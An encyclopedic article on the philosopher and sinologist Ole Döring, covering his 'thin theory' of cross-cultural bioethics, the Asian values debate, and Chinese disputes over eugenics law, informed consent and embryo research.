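# Ole Döring on Chinese ethical traditions and the governance of technology

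## Who Ole Döring is and what debate the work belongs to

Ole Döring, born in 1965, is a German philosopher and sinologist (a scholar of Chinese language, history and thought) who writes on the ethics of medicine, research and technology in China and Europe. Most of his work is in bioethics, the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. In bioethical debates, people often defend or attack a practice by pointing out that it belongs to Chinese or Western culture. Since the mid-1990s, Döring has repeatedly asked what this can prove.

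In the 1990s this was a practical matter, because China was building up its genetics research, foreign scientists and companies were taking an interest, and there were hardly any common ethical rules for such work. Döring disagreed both with those who held that China simply had to catch up with Western standards and with those who replied that Asian societies had their own values and could set standards to match.

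### Training and projects

Döring studied sinology and philosophy in Tübingen from 1986 and, from 1990, in Göttingen, where he added Japanese studies. His CV, hosted by Freie Universität Berlin, lists a 1993 master's thesis on the reach of the categorical imperative, Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everybody to follow. He then worked on a three-year project comparing the "good argument" in Chinese and German philosophy. The CV lists no degree in medicine or biology, and Döring came to medical ethics from moral theory and Chinese texts.

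Döring began turning to medicine in 1995, when the Dr. Helmut Storz Foundation and the Institute of Asian Affairs in Hamburg invited him to explore medical ethics in China, with a focus on human genetics, as he recalls in *Introducing a 'Thin Theory' for Cross-Cultural Hermeneutics in Medical Ethics* (2001). He spent six months at Hong Kong University in 1996 and then worked at the Hamburg institute until 2002. The project expanded to cover all of biomedical ethics and a region from Japan to Malaysia.

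In China, Döring found a small debate already under way. Biologists on the Chinese Human Genome Project had set up a section for its ethical, legal and social implications and were working with a group connected with a national bioethics programme at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Philosophers in Taiwan had started to apply ideas from the ancient Chinese schools to modern medicine. Work was difficult for all of them because nobody knew how much open discussion the authorities would tolerate, especially on family planning and eugenics, and because hospitals, laws and teaching needed rebuilding in most places after the Cultural Revolution.

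Döring also noticed two abuses that reinforced each other. Some people in China excused misconduct by arguing that moral standards are relative to culture, and some international companies allowed themselves to suspend in Asia the standards that bound them at home. He was most struck by how much China's problems resembled Germany's, though China was much poorer and less stable. He concluded, "The bioethical problems of China are bioethical problems of humankind." This conclusion rests on his own fieldwork and conversations, not on a survey, which limits how far it can be generalized.

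From 2002 to 2006 Döring belonged to a German Research Foundation (DFG) research group on cross-cultural bioethics at Ruhr University Bochum, where he studied the images of the human being found in Chinese bioethical discussion. His 2002 doctoral thesis at Bochum became the book *Chinas Bioethik verstehen* ("Understanding China's Bioethics", 2004). The publisher's description contrasts the fear at the time that China might dissolve into a "Western" bioethics with the fear that German standards might give way to an "Eastern" pragmatism. According to the description, Döring answers that every ethics begins by recognising the other person as a maker of ethical designs, and so as a creator of culture.

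Döring next worked on BIONET, a project of Chinese and European partners on the ethical governance of biological and biomedical research, which ran under the European Commission's Sixth Framework Programme. He was a principal investigator from 2006 to 2009, helped to coordinate the consortium, sat on its steering committee and edited its textbook. As a philosopher, he had been asking how people from different cultures understand one another. The project's focus on governance meant that he now also dealt with the committees and procedures through which they run a clinical trial together.

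In 2012 Döring completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. His thesis examined the good order of life as a constant in the ethical regulation of biomedicine, and set German and Chinese positions against each other. His habilitation lecture discussed Kant and Confucius together on the idea of humaneness. He taught as a professor of sinology at Freie Universität Berlin in 2015 and 2016. He also ran a Sino-German network for public health and bioethics at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital.

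Döring had meanwhile gained a standing in Chinese institutions that few European ethicists have. The University of Kent's profile *Professor Ole Doring* (2015) lists honorary appointments at the National Human Genome Center in Shanghai and at universities in Dalian and Changsha, and a 2009 award from the Chinese journal *Medicine and Philosophy*, which he was the first European to receive.

Table.Media's *Ole Doering* (March 2023), the most recent dated account of his position, reported that he had been professor of comparative cultural studies at Hunan Normal University in Changsha for two years. An undated directory entry, *Ole Döring*, lists the same chair and also calls him a Privatdozent (a qualified lecturer without a chair) in Karlsruhe. KIT's page *Privatdozent Dr. phil. Ole Döring* confirms the Karlsruhe title. In the 2023 profile he urges more Germans to study in China and praises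 the freedom that researchers, especially foreigners, have there. Readers may want to bear the Hunan post in mind when he writes about the Chinese state, but his main writings on method predate it by years.

### The "Asian values" debate

The dispute that Döring's work belongs to began in diplomacy and was most prominent in the 1990s. In 1993, shortly before a world conference on human rights in Vienna, representatives of Asian governments met in Bangkok and issued a declaration setting out an Asian perspective on human rights. In *The Alleged Asian Values and Their Implications for Bioethics*, Yu, a philosopher at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, writes that the phrase "Asian values" became popular largely from then on. When journalists asked Wm. Theodore de Bary what Asian values were, he had never heard of the term, although he had studied Asian civilisations for more than fifty years.

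The governments of Singapore and Malaysia did most to define "Asian values". Singapore drew up a list of "shared values" in 1991. The final list put the nation before the community and society above the self. It also included the family as the basic unit of society, consensus over contention, racial and religious harmony and, as a late addition, regard and community support for the individual. Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister, later named community and family, respect for authority, and hard work. Beijing supported the talk of Asian values but based its own case on national sovereignty and on China's stage of development, at which it said survival and economic growth mattered more than civil liberties. Later readers often overlook this difference and assume that the Chinese government based its case on Confucius.

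To justify separate standards, the claim needs a factual premise and a moral one. The factual premise is that Asian societies rank the community above the individual. The moral premise is that an ethical rule binds people only if their own culture supports it. If both are true, a rule such as one requiring the individual patient's consent does not automatically apply in Asia.

Yu disputes the factual premise. Governments that benefit from obedience are unreliable sources on what their citizens value, and more than 100 Asian non-governmental organisations endorsed a rival declaration in Bangkok that affirmed universal human rights. Asia had some 3.4 billion people with Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic, Hindu and other traditions. The supposedly Asian list also looks much like lists of "African values" that other writers had compiled, and like the moral code of Victorian England. To Yu this suggests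 that the real contrast is between communitarian and individualist outlooks, both of which have followers everywhere.

He does not reject the idea entirely. In David Hitchcock's 1994 survey, respondents from East Asia and the United States marked the social values they thought critically important to people in their country. The Asian respondents most often chose an orderly society and social harmony, while the Americans most often chose freedom of expression and personal freedom. Yet freedom of expression and the accountability of public officials were in both groups' top six. Because the question asked people to describe their compatriots, the answers may partly reflect national self-images, and Yu warns against treating the results as conclusive. Still, they fit the modest claim that many people in Asia give social values more weight, and they fit the idea of a clash of civilisations much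 less well.

In bioethics, the debate centred on a framework that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979. It rests on four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Yu objects that the framework counts social values only if they can be translated into the rights or interests of individuals. Counting them in their own right changes the ethical verdict on certain practices. Some Asian hospitals let the family decide on treatment under a physician's guidance. A state might offer artificial insemination only to infertile married couples, using their own sperm and eggs, to protect the structure of the family. Singapore gave women in its civil service smaller medical benefits than men, and its prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, defended this as a way to channel benefits through the head of the family.

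Yu's example of organ sales shows that appealing to social values settles little by itself. One can say that a society regards organs as useful things and may therefore trade in them, or that it prizes human dignity and must therefore forbid the trade. In the end, Yu wants both Asia and the West to add social values to individual rights without letting them override those rights.

Döring challenges the moral premise more strongly. He argues that even when a culture does hold a value, this alone does not make the value right. His 2001 "thin theory" sets out how people might argue across cultures without assuming that it does. He did not oppose Asian bioethics as an enterprise. In 2002 the Asian Bioethics Association made him its representative for Western Europe, and his *Some Observations on the IV Asian Bioethics Conference* welcomed the papers from its Seoul meeting as a sign of a new phase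 in global bioethics. In *'(East) Asia' as a platform for debate*, Sleeboom-Faulkner (2023) gives a reason why the label can be harmless. She argues that people call their bioethics "Asian" mostly to build ties among Asian countries, and less out of inward-looking regionalism.

The argument over autonomy has outlasted the diplomatic slogan. Tan and Neo (2026), in *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect for Autonomy*, describe the Confucian critique as persistent. Jecker and Chung (2026), in *Lessons from "li"*, compare East Asian approaches, drawn mainly from Confucian ethics, with those more common in the West.

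### A few Confucian terms

Confucianism takes its Western name from Confucius (Kongzi), who taught in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE. It has no church or single creed, but it is held together by a body of classic texts that scholars have read, taught and argued over for more than two thousand years. Two early followers already disagreed about something as basic as human nature. Mencius thought it tends towards the good, while Xunzi thought people become good only through effort and training. Anyone who reports what "Confucianism" holds about a new technology has therefore chosen one interpretation of the tradition among several.

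Three terms recur in nearly all of these readings. *Ren* (仁), humaneness, is care for other people. Mencius traced it to a heart that cannot bear to see others suffer, giving the example of the alarm anyone feels on seeing a child about to fall into a well. *Yi* (義), righteousness, is the sense of what is right to do, regardless of personal gain. The *junzi* (君子) is a person in whom such virtues have matured. The word once meant a nobleman by birth, but Confucius made it a title that people earn by working on their character.

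Döring uses a passage from Xunzi to show how *yi* can contribute to a modern debate. According to the passage, water and fire have vital energy but no life; plants have life but no knowledge; animals have knowledge but no *yi*. Human beings have all four and so rank highest in the world. In *China and Eugenics*, Döring (2000) takes this as evidence that Chinese thinkers had an idea of human dignity but expressed it in non-Western terms. He also finds it attractive that Xunzi gives humans this rank without metaphysically separating them from the rest of nature.

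### Why genetics and stem cells were the test cases

Technology governance means the laws, review bodies, professional norms and public debate by which a society steers a technology. Technology assessment is narrower. It is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, which experts carry out to advise policy makers and the public. An assessment of prenatal testing, for instance, might examine what happens to the balance of the sexes once parents can learn the sex of a fetus, while governance includes the statute that forbids doctors to tell them. Both require some view of which effects count as harm, and people disagree about the role of culture in forming that view.

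China's Mothers and Infants Health Care Law of 1995 brought eugenics fully into the debate. An official English translation of an earlier draft was titled "Eugenics Law", and foreign critics saw eugenics in the final text as well. Under Article 10, a couple in which a doctor finds certain serious genetic diseases may marry only if both partners agree to long-term contraception or sterilisation. Under Article 16, married couples with a serious disease are to act on the physician's advice. When Döring wrote, the International Genetics Federation was considering withdrawing its 1998 congress from Beijing in protest.

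He conceded that these articles needed revision, but pointed to provisions the critics had overlooked. The same law requires the signed agreement of the person concerned before any termination of pregnancy, bans identifying the sex of a fetus except on medical grounds, and obliges staff to keep patients' secrets. Its declared aim is to improve the "quality" (*suzhi*) of the newborn population, a word that in his view allows a eugenic reading but can also express a plain wish for healthier children. Taiwan had had a law with "eugenics" in its name since 1984, and it had drawn no comparable protest. The comparison exposes a double standard among the critics, but it does little to defend Article 10, under which people may have to consent to sterilisation to get a marriage licence. Döring left his analysis of that article for later.

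Stem cell research raised the question of the embryo's moral status, since deriving embryonic stem cells normally destroys an embryo. Some writers held that Chinese tradition does not regard the unborn as a full human life and values it like a part of the mother's body. If that were true, and if tradition settled the matter, China could permit research that Germany forbids. Döring answered that Europeans were no more consistent, because their fertility clinics legally thawed and discarded surplus embryos while other Europeans campaigned even against contraception. He also cited Xunzi against the idea that Chinese thought reduces people to bodies. That reply is weaker than it looks, because Xunzi ties human rank to moral capacity, which an embryo has not yet developed. Döring grants that the ancient thinkers could not have known of such problems. For his purposes, that makes the new biology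 a good test, because no classic contains a rule about embryos in a laboratory, and whoever appeals to tradition has to interpret it and give reasons for the interpretation.

The same pattern of argument has since appeared in debates about AI. BMJ's post *Confucian-inspired global bioethics* (2025) objects that the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health care leans Western, because it protects dignity, privacy, confidentiality and informed consent but neglects the social relationships in which people use the technology. The post asks the organisation to recognise the value of relationships between humans and AI, which would make the common standard fuller rather than create an Asian exemption. Döring's publication list, which runs to 2016, includes work on technology assessment but no title on AI. There appears to be no statement by him on AI on English- or German-language web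 pages, though there may be one on Chinese pages.

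## What an appeal to culture can justify

In 1998 Mao Xin, a Chinese representative to the World Health Organization, told *New Scientist* about a survey that had found overwhelming support for eugenics among Chinese geneticists. Mao defended the result by saying that Chinese culture is quite different and is concerned with the good of society, not that of the individual. The German sinologist Heiner Roetz cites this in *The End of Ethical Universalism?*, a paper from a 2007 colloquium, as a provocative example of the common argument that outsiders have no business objecting to a norm that belongs to another culture. Döring's "thin theory" of 2001 is largely an answer to such arguments. It is a theory of cross-cultural ethics, called thin because it rests on few, plainly worded assumptions.

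### Two definitions of culture

Döring thinks people use "culture" too loosely for it to support a moral argument. Sometimes they mean everything a people has created, in the sense of folklore or the arts pages of a newspaper. At other times they mean whatever humans have made, as opposed to what nature provides. Patent law relies on that contrast, since a company may patent something that human work has turned into an invention but not something it finds in the biosphere. Neither usage explains why a cultural norm should bind anybody.

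He therefore proposes a purely descriptive definition of culture as all the products of human spiritual activity, which have intrinsic value at least for certain people under certain circumstances. ("Spiritual" probably translates the German *geistig*, which covers intellectual as well as religious life.) A surgical technique, a marriage custom and a statute all count, whether or not the people who value them are right to do so.

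Döring also gives a prescriptive definition of culture, from the theologian and physician Albert Schweitzer. For Schweitzer, the essence of culture is the ethical completion of the individual and of society. Material progress matters to culture too, but whoever wants culture wants universal progress and treats ethics as the highest value. Döring sees a resemblance to the Confucian understanding of culture (*wen*, 文), and stresses that Schweitzer meant a culture of humankind, not of any regional tradition.

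Mao's defence sounds convincing only if the two senses of "culture" are confused. Support for eugenics may well belong to the culture of Chinese geneticists in the descriptive sense, but that does not show whether it is right. In Schweitzer's sense, the support would count as culture only if it made people and society ethically better, which is what the critics dispute.

### Why belonging is not enough

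Döring does not number the steps of his reasoning, but they come to this:

1. Cultures contain achievements such as medicine, and they also contain foot binding and female circumcision.
2. So the fact that a norm belongs to a culture does not show that the norm is valid.
3. Anyone who makes a moral claim on other people owes them reasons that they can assess.
4. "It belongs to our culture" is, taken alone, no such reason.
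5. Therefore cultural belonging by itself gives a norm no authority over anybody.

A relativist will object that calling foot binding outrageous applies a standard that itself comes from some culture. Döring answers from the modest premise that most people would prefer a world in which moral talk can mean something and practices can improve. He does not claim an absolute standard, and he doubts that anyone can have a "true" opinion on whether culture has intrinsic value. A determined relativist can reject even Döring's modest premise, but can then no longer say that outsiders ought to respect local customs, because that is itself a moral claim across cultures.

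The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Döring confines to norms used to claim power over others. A woman who fasts because her religion prescribes it therefore doesn't have to justify it to anyone. The distinction is harder to apply when people invoke a tradition to claim authority over its own members. Döring's argument implies that a daughter who rejects her family's view of how she should live is one of the "others" to whom her relatives owe reasons. A defender of the tradition would reply that she was never an outsider to her own family, and much of the dispute over medical consent depends on that reply.

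Culture still has two roles in Döring's account. It is a source of ideas, as when he drew a concept of human dignity from Xunzi's ranking of living things. It is also the context in which people apply a norm, and a rule that ignores how a hospital works will fail there. An argument's origin may matter to a historian, a psychologist, or anyone trying to understand the argument, but for Döring it has no bearing on whether the argument is good.

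### The rules of the thin theory

If reasons alone count, people from different cultures need a way to exchange them. The thin theory's main purpose is to promote understanding, and Döring is willing to set aside most metaphysical disputes about truth for now.

His first concern is language. He accepts English as the working language of bioethics for practical reasons, but he wants participants to use it plainly and tolerate one another's mistakes. He asks whether native speakers would make the same effort to learn Chinese. He also wants listeners to presume that the speaker makes sense. His maxim is that "it must be possible to understand the other because he talks reasonably", which resembles what philosophers of language call the principle of charity. The maxim does not require agreement, since a listener can understand Mao's reasoning and still reject it.

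Döring would in principle let anyone with an independent and reasonable moral claim take part, including nurses, administrators and members of different generations. Arguments should be judged on their quality, regardless of the speaker's rank or official position. He has in mind countries where politics might otherwise influence who gets to speak. He would also have organisers over-represent developing countries for a while, because so few voices currently come from them.

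These two rules of admission are hard to combine, because somebody must judge the quality of arguments, and the judges will often come from the wealthy institutions whose dominance the extra seats are supposed to correct. Döring does not say who should judge. The rules are more compatible if organisers apply over-representation when deciding whom to invite, and quality when deciding how much weight to give each argument in the discussion.

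The theory also places the burden of proof on whoever interferes with another person's integrity, life or wellbeing, for example by withdrawing treatment. They have to show in a fair and open procedure that the act is legitimate. This is a substantial moral commitment, and it makes the theory somewhat thicker than its name suggests. Döring also recommends that participants work through real and invented clinical cases before they generalise about cultures.

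### Words that change in translation

Plain language matters most where a dictionary offers a ready equivalent. The Chinese word *yousheng* literally means something like "to bear well". Translators usually render it as "eugenics", with unwelcome political and legal consequences, as in the dispute over China's 1995 health law. *Anlesi* means "peaceful death". Translating it as "euthanasia", a term Döring calls notoriously doubtful, brings in debates that the Chinese speaker may not have had in mind.

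His advice has a limit, because a milder translation can also hide what a programme does. If a programme presses couples with hereditary diseases not to have children, critics may have good grounds to call it eugenics, whatever its Chinese name literally means. Readers can learn from the literal meaning what the speaker said, but they still have to look at the practice itself.

Even Germans and Americans can misunderstand each other over the word "autonomy". For Kant it means self-legislation, in which a person gives herself the moral law. In English-language bioethics it usually means that patients may decide about their own treatment, for whatever reasons they like. Döring found the difference hard to get used to, especially because many English-speaking writers cite Kant for their version. He proposes replacing the word with "self-legislation", "self-determination" or "self-expression",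 depending on what the writer means.

Döring makes an exception for "dignity", which he wants to keep as a regulative idea, Kant's term for an idea that guides inquiry or action without describing a known object. On this reading, to say that a patient has dignity is to say that she is worth protecting unconditionally, for her own sake. This leaves open what protection requires, so two people can share the idea and still disagree about a particular treatment. Döring warns them not to mistake their own legal or moral interpretation of dignity for the idea itself.

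In *Asian and Western Bioethics*, Sass (2004) compared Beauchamp and Childress's four principles with a European list that includes dignity and vulnerability, and with a list for Asian readers that includes compassion and *dharma* (responsibility). He found no essential difference between the three lists, but added that words carry different authority in different traditions, so the choice of words still matters. This complicates the case for plain words, because a neutral paraphrase of *dharma* may be clearer to foreigners but persuade nobody in the tradition it comes from.

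### The consent form in Shanghai

Döring uses the example of a doctor in Shanghai to test whether large cultural concepts are useful. He asks what the doctor should do if Asians really do value their families more than Westerners do, an assumption he considers flawed. Only one person, either the patient or a guardian, can legally sign the consent form, and Döring reports that this was true in every country he had studied. Such rules are meant everywhere to protect and benefit the patient. Families take part in decisions in different ways, but talk of "Asian" and "Western" values does not help the doctor deal with a particular family.

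The legal part of this example was very probably wrong for surgery in China at the time. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Medical Institutions* dates from 1994. In the 2016 text, Article 33 required hospitals to obtain the patient's consent to an operation and the consent and signature of a relative or other related person. Liu (2024), in *Obligation, Informed Consent, and Health-Care Reforms in China*, lists Article 33 of the 1994 version among the provisions that brought informed consent into Chinese law. The doctor in Shanghai had a good reason to care about the family, because the hospital needed a relative's signature.

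Chinese law has since moved towards Döring's description. Article 1219 of the National People's Congress's *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since 2021, requires medical staff to explain the risks and alternatives of an operation to the patient and obtain the patient's express consent. Where this is "impossible or inappropriate", they turn to close relatives instead. The State Council then rewrote its own regulation. The new version, which took effect on 1 May 2022, follows the Civil Code closely and no longer requires a relative's additional signature. In a 2022 comparison of the old and new texts, the law firm Han Kun explains that the revision was part of a wider clean-up that included regulations at odds with the Code.

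The word "inappropriate" still allows a doctor to speak to the relatives instead of the patient, for example when the doctor fears that a cancer diagnosis would devastate the patient. Döring's point holds here despite his legal mistake, because the doctor cannot tell from a general statement about Asian families whether this patient wants to know, or whether these relatives have interests of their own.

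Practice is looser than the statute. Liu describes doctors who let the family decide and then have the patient sign as a formality. Ma and Yan (2024), in *Analysis and Research on Implementation Status of Informed Consent in Surgery*, checked 276 surgical records from one large hospital from the first half of 2022. Patients' and doctors' signatures were fairly complete, but information about alternative treatments was inadequate, and forms signed by someone other than the patient were not handled to standard. The regulation changed during those months and the sample covers a single hospital, so the result is weak evidence about China as a whole.

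Döring's argument implies that a rule is not right merely because it is part of Chinese law or tradition, so neither the old legal requirement of a relative's signature nor its repeal settles who ought to consent.

### Fan and Engelhardt: a difference at the root

Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, has made the most developed case for family consent. In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, Fan (1997) argues that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy share no common core, whereas many bioethicists believe that a principle such as autonomy has the same abstract content everywhere and that cultures merely interpret it differently. On his account, the Western principle lets the individual decide, treats a person's good as subjective and promotes independence. The East Asian principle lets the family decide, treats the good as objective and promotes "harmonious dependence".

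The difference is large in practice. According to Liu's summary of Fan's position, if a competent patient refuses an operation and a relative disagrees, the doctor should not simply accept the refusal. A family representative talks to the doctor, the patient and the other relatives, then signs the form.

Döring's advice about language makes this dispute easier to grasp. Without the word "autonomy", the question is who should decide, and both sides understand it well enough but give incompatible answers. Fan can grant this and still maintain that the answers rest on different ideas of what is good for a person, which a change of wording will not remove.

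Fan (2015), in *Family-Oriented Informed Consent*, defends a version in which patient and family share authority. Seriously ill people are often confused, while relatives who have shared their lives can tell whether a decision fits the person they know. In intensive care there is seldom a clear moment for a patient to say "enough", and a living will cannot set one in advance. Fan also draws on other contributors to the volume. Rui Deng proposes that a family may veto a member's participation in a significant medical experiment but may never force anyone to take part. Wenqing Zhao discusses a wife who hid her husband's cancer from him because she feared he would lose the courage to fight it, and reports that people in mainland China generally admired her.

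Readers anywhere can weigh most of these reasons. Jeffrey Bishop and Ana Iltis, two American contributors, make similar points about patients in the United States. This counts against the idea that the two ethics share nothing, and it means that Fan largely argues in the way the thin theory requires. The public's admiration for the wife is different because it shows what people approve of, not whether they are right to.

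Liu also reports three reasons on the other side from the bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie: patients can feel lonely and abandoned when others hide the truth from them, relatives can support a patient better once everyone knows, and shared consent can harm the weaker members of families where power is unequal. Whether family consent has Confucian roots is also in doubt, because Kwan argues in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism* that Confucian harmony calls for peaceful cooperation among different personalities and does not require them to agree.

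A deeper difficulty for Döring is what to presume about a patient's wishes. Fan quotes the American philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, who observed that individualists presume a patient wants to decide alone unless the patient expressly asks for the family to be involved. Fan would presume the opposite. A hospital has to adopt one presumption or the other before the patient has said anything, and neither is neutral. Döring's rule that whoever interferes must justify the interference does not settle which to adopt, because the parties disagree about whether the wife interferes by concealing the diagnosis or the doctor interferes by insisting on revealing it.

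Engelhardt thought such disagreements run through all of bioethics. His introduction to *Global Bioethics: The Collapse of Consensus* traces them to "intractable moral diversity", and a 2009 paper, also titled *Global Bioethics*, attributes claims of consensus to the sociology of the field. If he is right, people can follow every rule of the thin theory and still not resolve their disagreement.

Yet Engelhardt's own account of the family does not divide East from West. *The Family* (2013) contrasts the view that the family is a given reality with fixed roles for parents and children with the liberal view that its members create it and may shape it as they like. Traditional Christianity and Confucianism both support the first view. A conservative Christian in Texas may therefore side with Fan against a liberal in Shanghai. Such divisions make agreement harder to reach, and they also make it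 harder for anyone to speak for a whole culture.

### Are "reason" and "dignity" neutral?

Critics can raise the same concern about the terms of the thin theory. Secular powers have long used "reason" to claim superiority, and "dignity" has a European history. Döring concedes that the associations of rationality can do damage in cross-cultural debate, but he keeps reasonable argument as a working principle because it requires participants to be fair, honest and modest. He adds that minorities are safest where they have room to develop and express themselves, and that recognising everyone's dignity rules out discriminating against people for being different.

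This practical defence does not prove that the words are neutral. It is strongest for "reason" in the minimal sense of giving and assessing arguments, since Fan and Engelhardt do that too. It is weaker for "dignity", because people can accept the idea and disagree about who has it. Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist whom Roetz quotes at length, makes a similar point about the rule against killing the innocent. Qiu says that Confucians do not apply it to fetuses, while Buddhists extend it to all animals. He concludes that such shared values do not amount to a universal ethics.

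Roetz takes Döring's side, though he also calls Döring's 2004 book the best account of the Chinese discussion, so his support comes from an ally. He mainly argues that every tradition offers several answers to a new question, so whoever chooses one has to give reasons other than the tradition itself. Even if Qiu is right about what most Confucians believe, a Confucian can still ask whether they should believe it.

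Roetz also points out that when each country appeals to its own values, research moves to wherever the rules are weakest. When he wrote, German law forbade scientists to produce embryonic stem cells at home but let them import the cells from abroad. Yang Xiangzhong, a researcher at the University of Connecticut, had advertised China in *Nature* in 2004 as a place with fewer moral objections to such work. These cases show that relativism is convenient for business, which is a reason to be suspicious of it but doesn't prove it false.

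Instead of separate cultural codes, Roetz proposes norms for human biotechnology that are acceptable to everyone the technology may affect, including, in theory, future generations. He presents this as informed consent on a larger scale, arguing that researchers cannot decide alone because cloning or changes to the human germline could alter the future of the species. Fan could object that giving each human being a say assumes the individual consent he disputes. To answer him, Roetz would have to show that people in family-centred traditions also have reason to want a say of their own. He could start with Nie's concern for the weaker members of a family.

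## Why Chinese ethics is neither one doctrine nor the state's doctrine

When Mao Xin defended eugenics by saying that Chinese culture puts society before the individual, he assumed that China has a single view on the matter and that its representatives can report it. These assumptions need separate answers, because China might have many moral traditions and a government that suppresses most of them, or one widely shared ethic that the government ignores. Döring rejects both, but his evidence is uneven.

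### The search for an Asian perspective

Some enthusiasts in Asia, Europe and America had expected Asian bioethics to produce radically new ideas of humanity that would contradict moral intuitions elsewhere. Döring found hardly any such ideas at the Asian Bioethics Association's fourth conference, in Seoul, and admitted that he had still "not learned what 'Asia' could be, taken as a perspective".

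The speakers treated even the same theme differently. Pinit Ratanakul showed how much political and social power good moral examples had in Thai AIDS activism. Leonardo de Castro, from the Philippines, discussed the trouble with using exemplary behaviour to encourage "selfless" organ donation. Döring thought a serious interest in ethics united the participants far more than being Asian did, and he regarded their variety as a resource. He had expressed a similar view after a workshop he organised in London in September 2000, with speakers from seven countries. Reporting on it in *Bioethics in Asia*, Döring (2001) describes culture as a process of transformation that has less to do with what people are than with what they want to become.

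Conferences are weak evidence about whole populations, because bioethicists who travel abroad and argue in English have often read the same books and may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours at home. Döring concludes that if there is an Asian essence, it will eventually become apparent once scholars in Asia do good ethics without worrying about being Asian.

### The Party's morality and its Chinese critics

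Chinese ethics looks most like a single doctrine to someone who reads only official statements. Döring (2000), in *Bildung und Ethik* ("Education and Ethics"), examines how the Communist Party tried to write one. At a national conference on morality in 1990, the theorist Xu Weicheng tasked the Party with drawing up a comprehensive "ethics plan" for 1.1 billion people, while admitting that nobody yet understood the matter clearly. Xu compared society to a body, and a person who opposes it to a cell that turns cancerous and finally destroys the body. Döring calls this attitude totalitarian in principle, because the Party would create, define, use and guard the moral system.

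Chinese writers had objected to such ideas. Song Xiren, who used the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* to defend self-sacrifice up to the point of death, reported that some critics dismissed collectivist ethics as a morality for blockheads. The educationist Wen Hanjiang distinguished teaching that pours knowledge into pupils from teaching that draws out abilities they already have, and considered the first kind indoctrination. Wen wrote before the crackdown of June 1989, and Döring notes that people have argued about education more cautiously since.

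Döring also finds a Confucian alternative to the official morality. The School of the Heart (*xinxue*), whose best-known thinker is Wang Yangming (1472–1529), goes back to Mencius and teaches that people have an inner moral knowledge, which learning brings out. It therefore trusts individuals to develop morally without a plan. Döring admits that this school is weak against state propaganda. He believes it has remained marginal because it is so hard to misuse as a means of staying in power. That seems too generous, because a government can quote a philosopher of conscience as easily as any other and then decide for itself whose conscience is sound.

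By 2000 Döring saw three main camps in Chinese medical ethics. One wanted a substantive ethics of responsibility, another thought in terms of markets and legal rules, and a third wanted to protect political stability under a nationalist ideology. Only the third matches what outsiders usually mean by the official line. The others had some influence too. Medical and ethical experts objected to the 1995 health law behind closed doors, and although they failed in part, they secured recognisable changes to the earlier "Eugenics Law" draft. The state-funded journal *Medicine and Philosophy* printed a surprisingly wide range of critics.

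Official ideals did not match the motives of most future doctors either. A 1999 study in that journal sorted medical students' reasons for choosing the profession into three moral grades. Only 19% gave a reason from the top grade, such as helping people, serving the people or realising a "socialist humanism". Another 73% were interested in the subject or wanted respect or success.

The philosophers in Taiwan belonged to none of these camps and worked outside the Party's control. The genome scientists and bioethicists on the mainland could not be sure how much they were allowed to say, so they probably disagreed more than they did in print.

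### Who gains from the picture of a single culture

Döring thinks that talk of one culture survives partly because it is useful. It suited people in China who excused misconduct on relativist grounds, though he does not say whether they were officials, doctors or researchers. Foreign firms also had an interest in this excuse. At the London workshop, the Philippine scholar Peter Sy described unethical biomedical research by Western companies in Asia.

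Döring (2004) gives the fullest account in *Zwischen moralischem Rubikon und rechtlichem Limes* ("Between Moral Rubicon and Legal Frontier"). He writes that Chinese research lobbyists were citing "cultural particularities" to make looser rules acceptable and to dispel ethical doubts. He also quotes a 2004 *Nature* article that presented China as ideal for clinical trials because hospitals were cheap and 100 million people would soon have cardiovascular disease. Those commercial advantages did not depend on what people in China thought about embryos.

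A case from Guangzhou shows how a gap in regulation can look like a difference in morals. In autumn 2003 it emerged that a New York team under the fertility specialist Jamie Grifo had worked with colleagues there on a treatment that the United States barred as too risky and ethically unacceptable. They created embryos by transferring cell nuclei and implanted the embryos, and two fetuses died in the womb, after 24 and 27 weeks. Many critics accused the team of exploiting the difference between American and Chinese rules. But China did not permit the procedure at the time, and none of the drafts under discussion would have allowed it. The legislature had not yet explicitly banned it, and did so in summer 2003.

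### Embryo research: a disagreement inside China

Whether the lobbyists were right about Chinese views is a separate matter. Döring put it to two leading embryo researchers in May 2004.

Sheng Huizhen, an embryologist in Shanghai, had trained in the United States and worked at its National Institutes of Health. She returned to China in 2001 to do research that American rules had prevented her from doing. Her method was to insert human cell nuclei into rabbit eggs and grow embryonic tissue from them. She pressed for draft rules, and ethicists at the national genome centre in Shanghai then wrote a set that allowed the method. A rival draft from Beijing, written mainly by ethicists and social scientists, prohibited it. Shanghai's local government recognised the Shanghai draft, and scientists used it to certify that their published work was ethically sound.

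Sheng told Döring that human life and its claim to protection can only plausibly begin when egg and sperm fuse. She exempted her hybrids from this claim because they could not develop to maturity, and she hoped they would eventually make human embryos unnecessary for stem cell research. Lu Guangxiu, the senior figure in Chinese reproductive medicine, disagreed. She argued that for about the first 14 days an embryo is morally a mass of tissue comparable to blood, although researchers may not use it however they like. She clearly put protecting the woman first, and she rejected any clinic culture that encourages women to donate eggs.

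Sheng, who trained in America, was close to conservative positions in Europe and North America, while Lu, who had spent her whole life in China, sounded like a "Western" libertarian. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the lobbyists' picture. Two interviews cannot show how common either view was, and both women had research interests at stake, but the interviews are enough to refute the claim that Chinese culture dictates one answer.

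Chinese customs are also inconsistent. Tradition counts a newborn as one year old, and many educated parents talk and play music to the child in the womb. But families traditionally called a baby by a provisional "milk name" until it seemed likely to survive. Döring concludes that China has no "cultural consensus" on when a human being deserves protection.

Confucianism does not reliably favour the researchers either. Döring found one Confucian-inspired view among Chinese ethicists that anyone who wants to judge an embryo's status must first ask what entitles them to judge. On this view, they need a real relationship with the unborn, so the decision belongs mainly to the mother or the couple, and a scientist who cares only about science has no standing to make it. Roetz likewise rejects the contrast between a restrictive Christian West and a permissive Confucian China.

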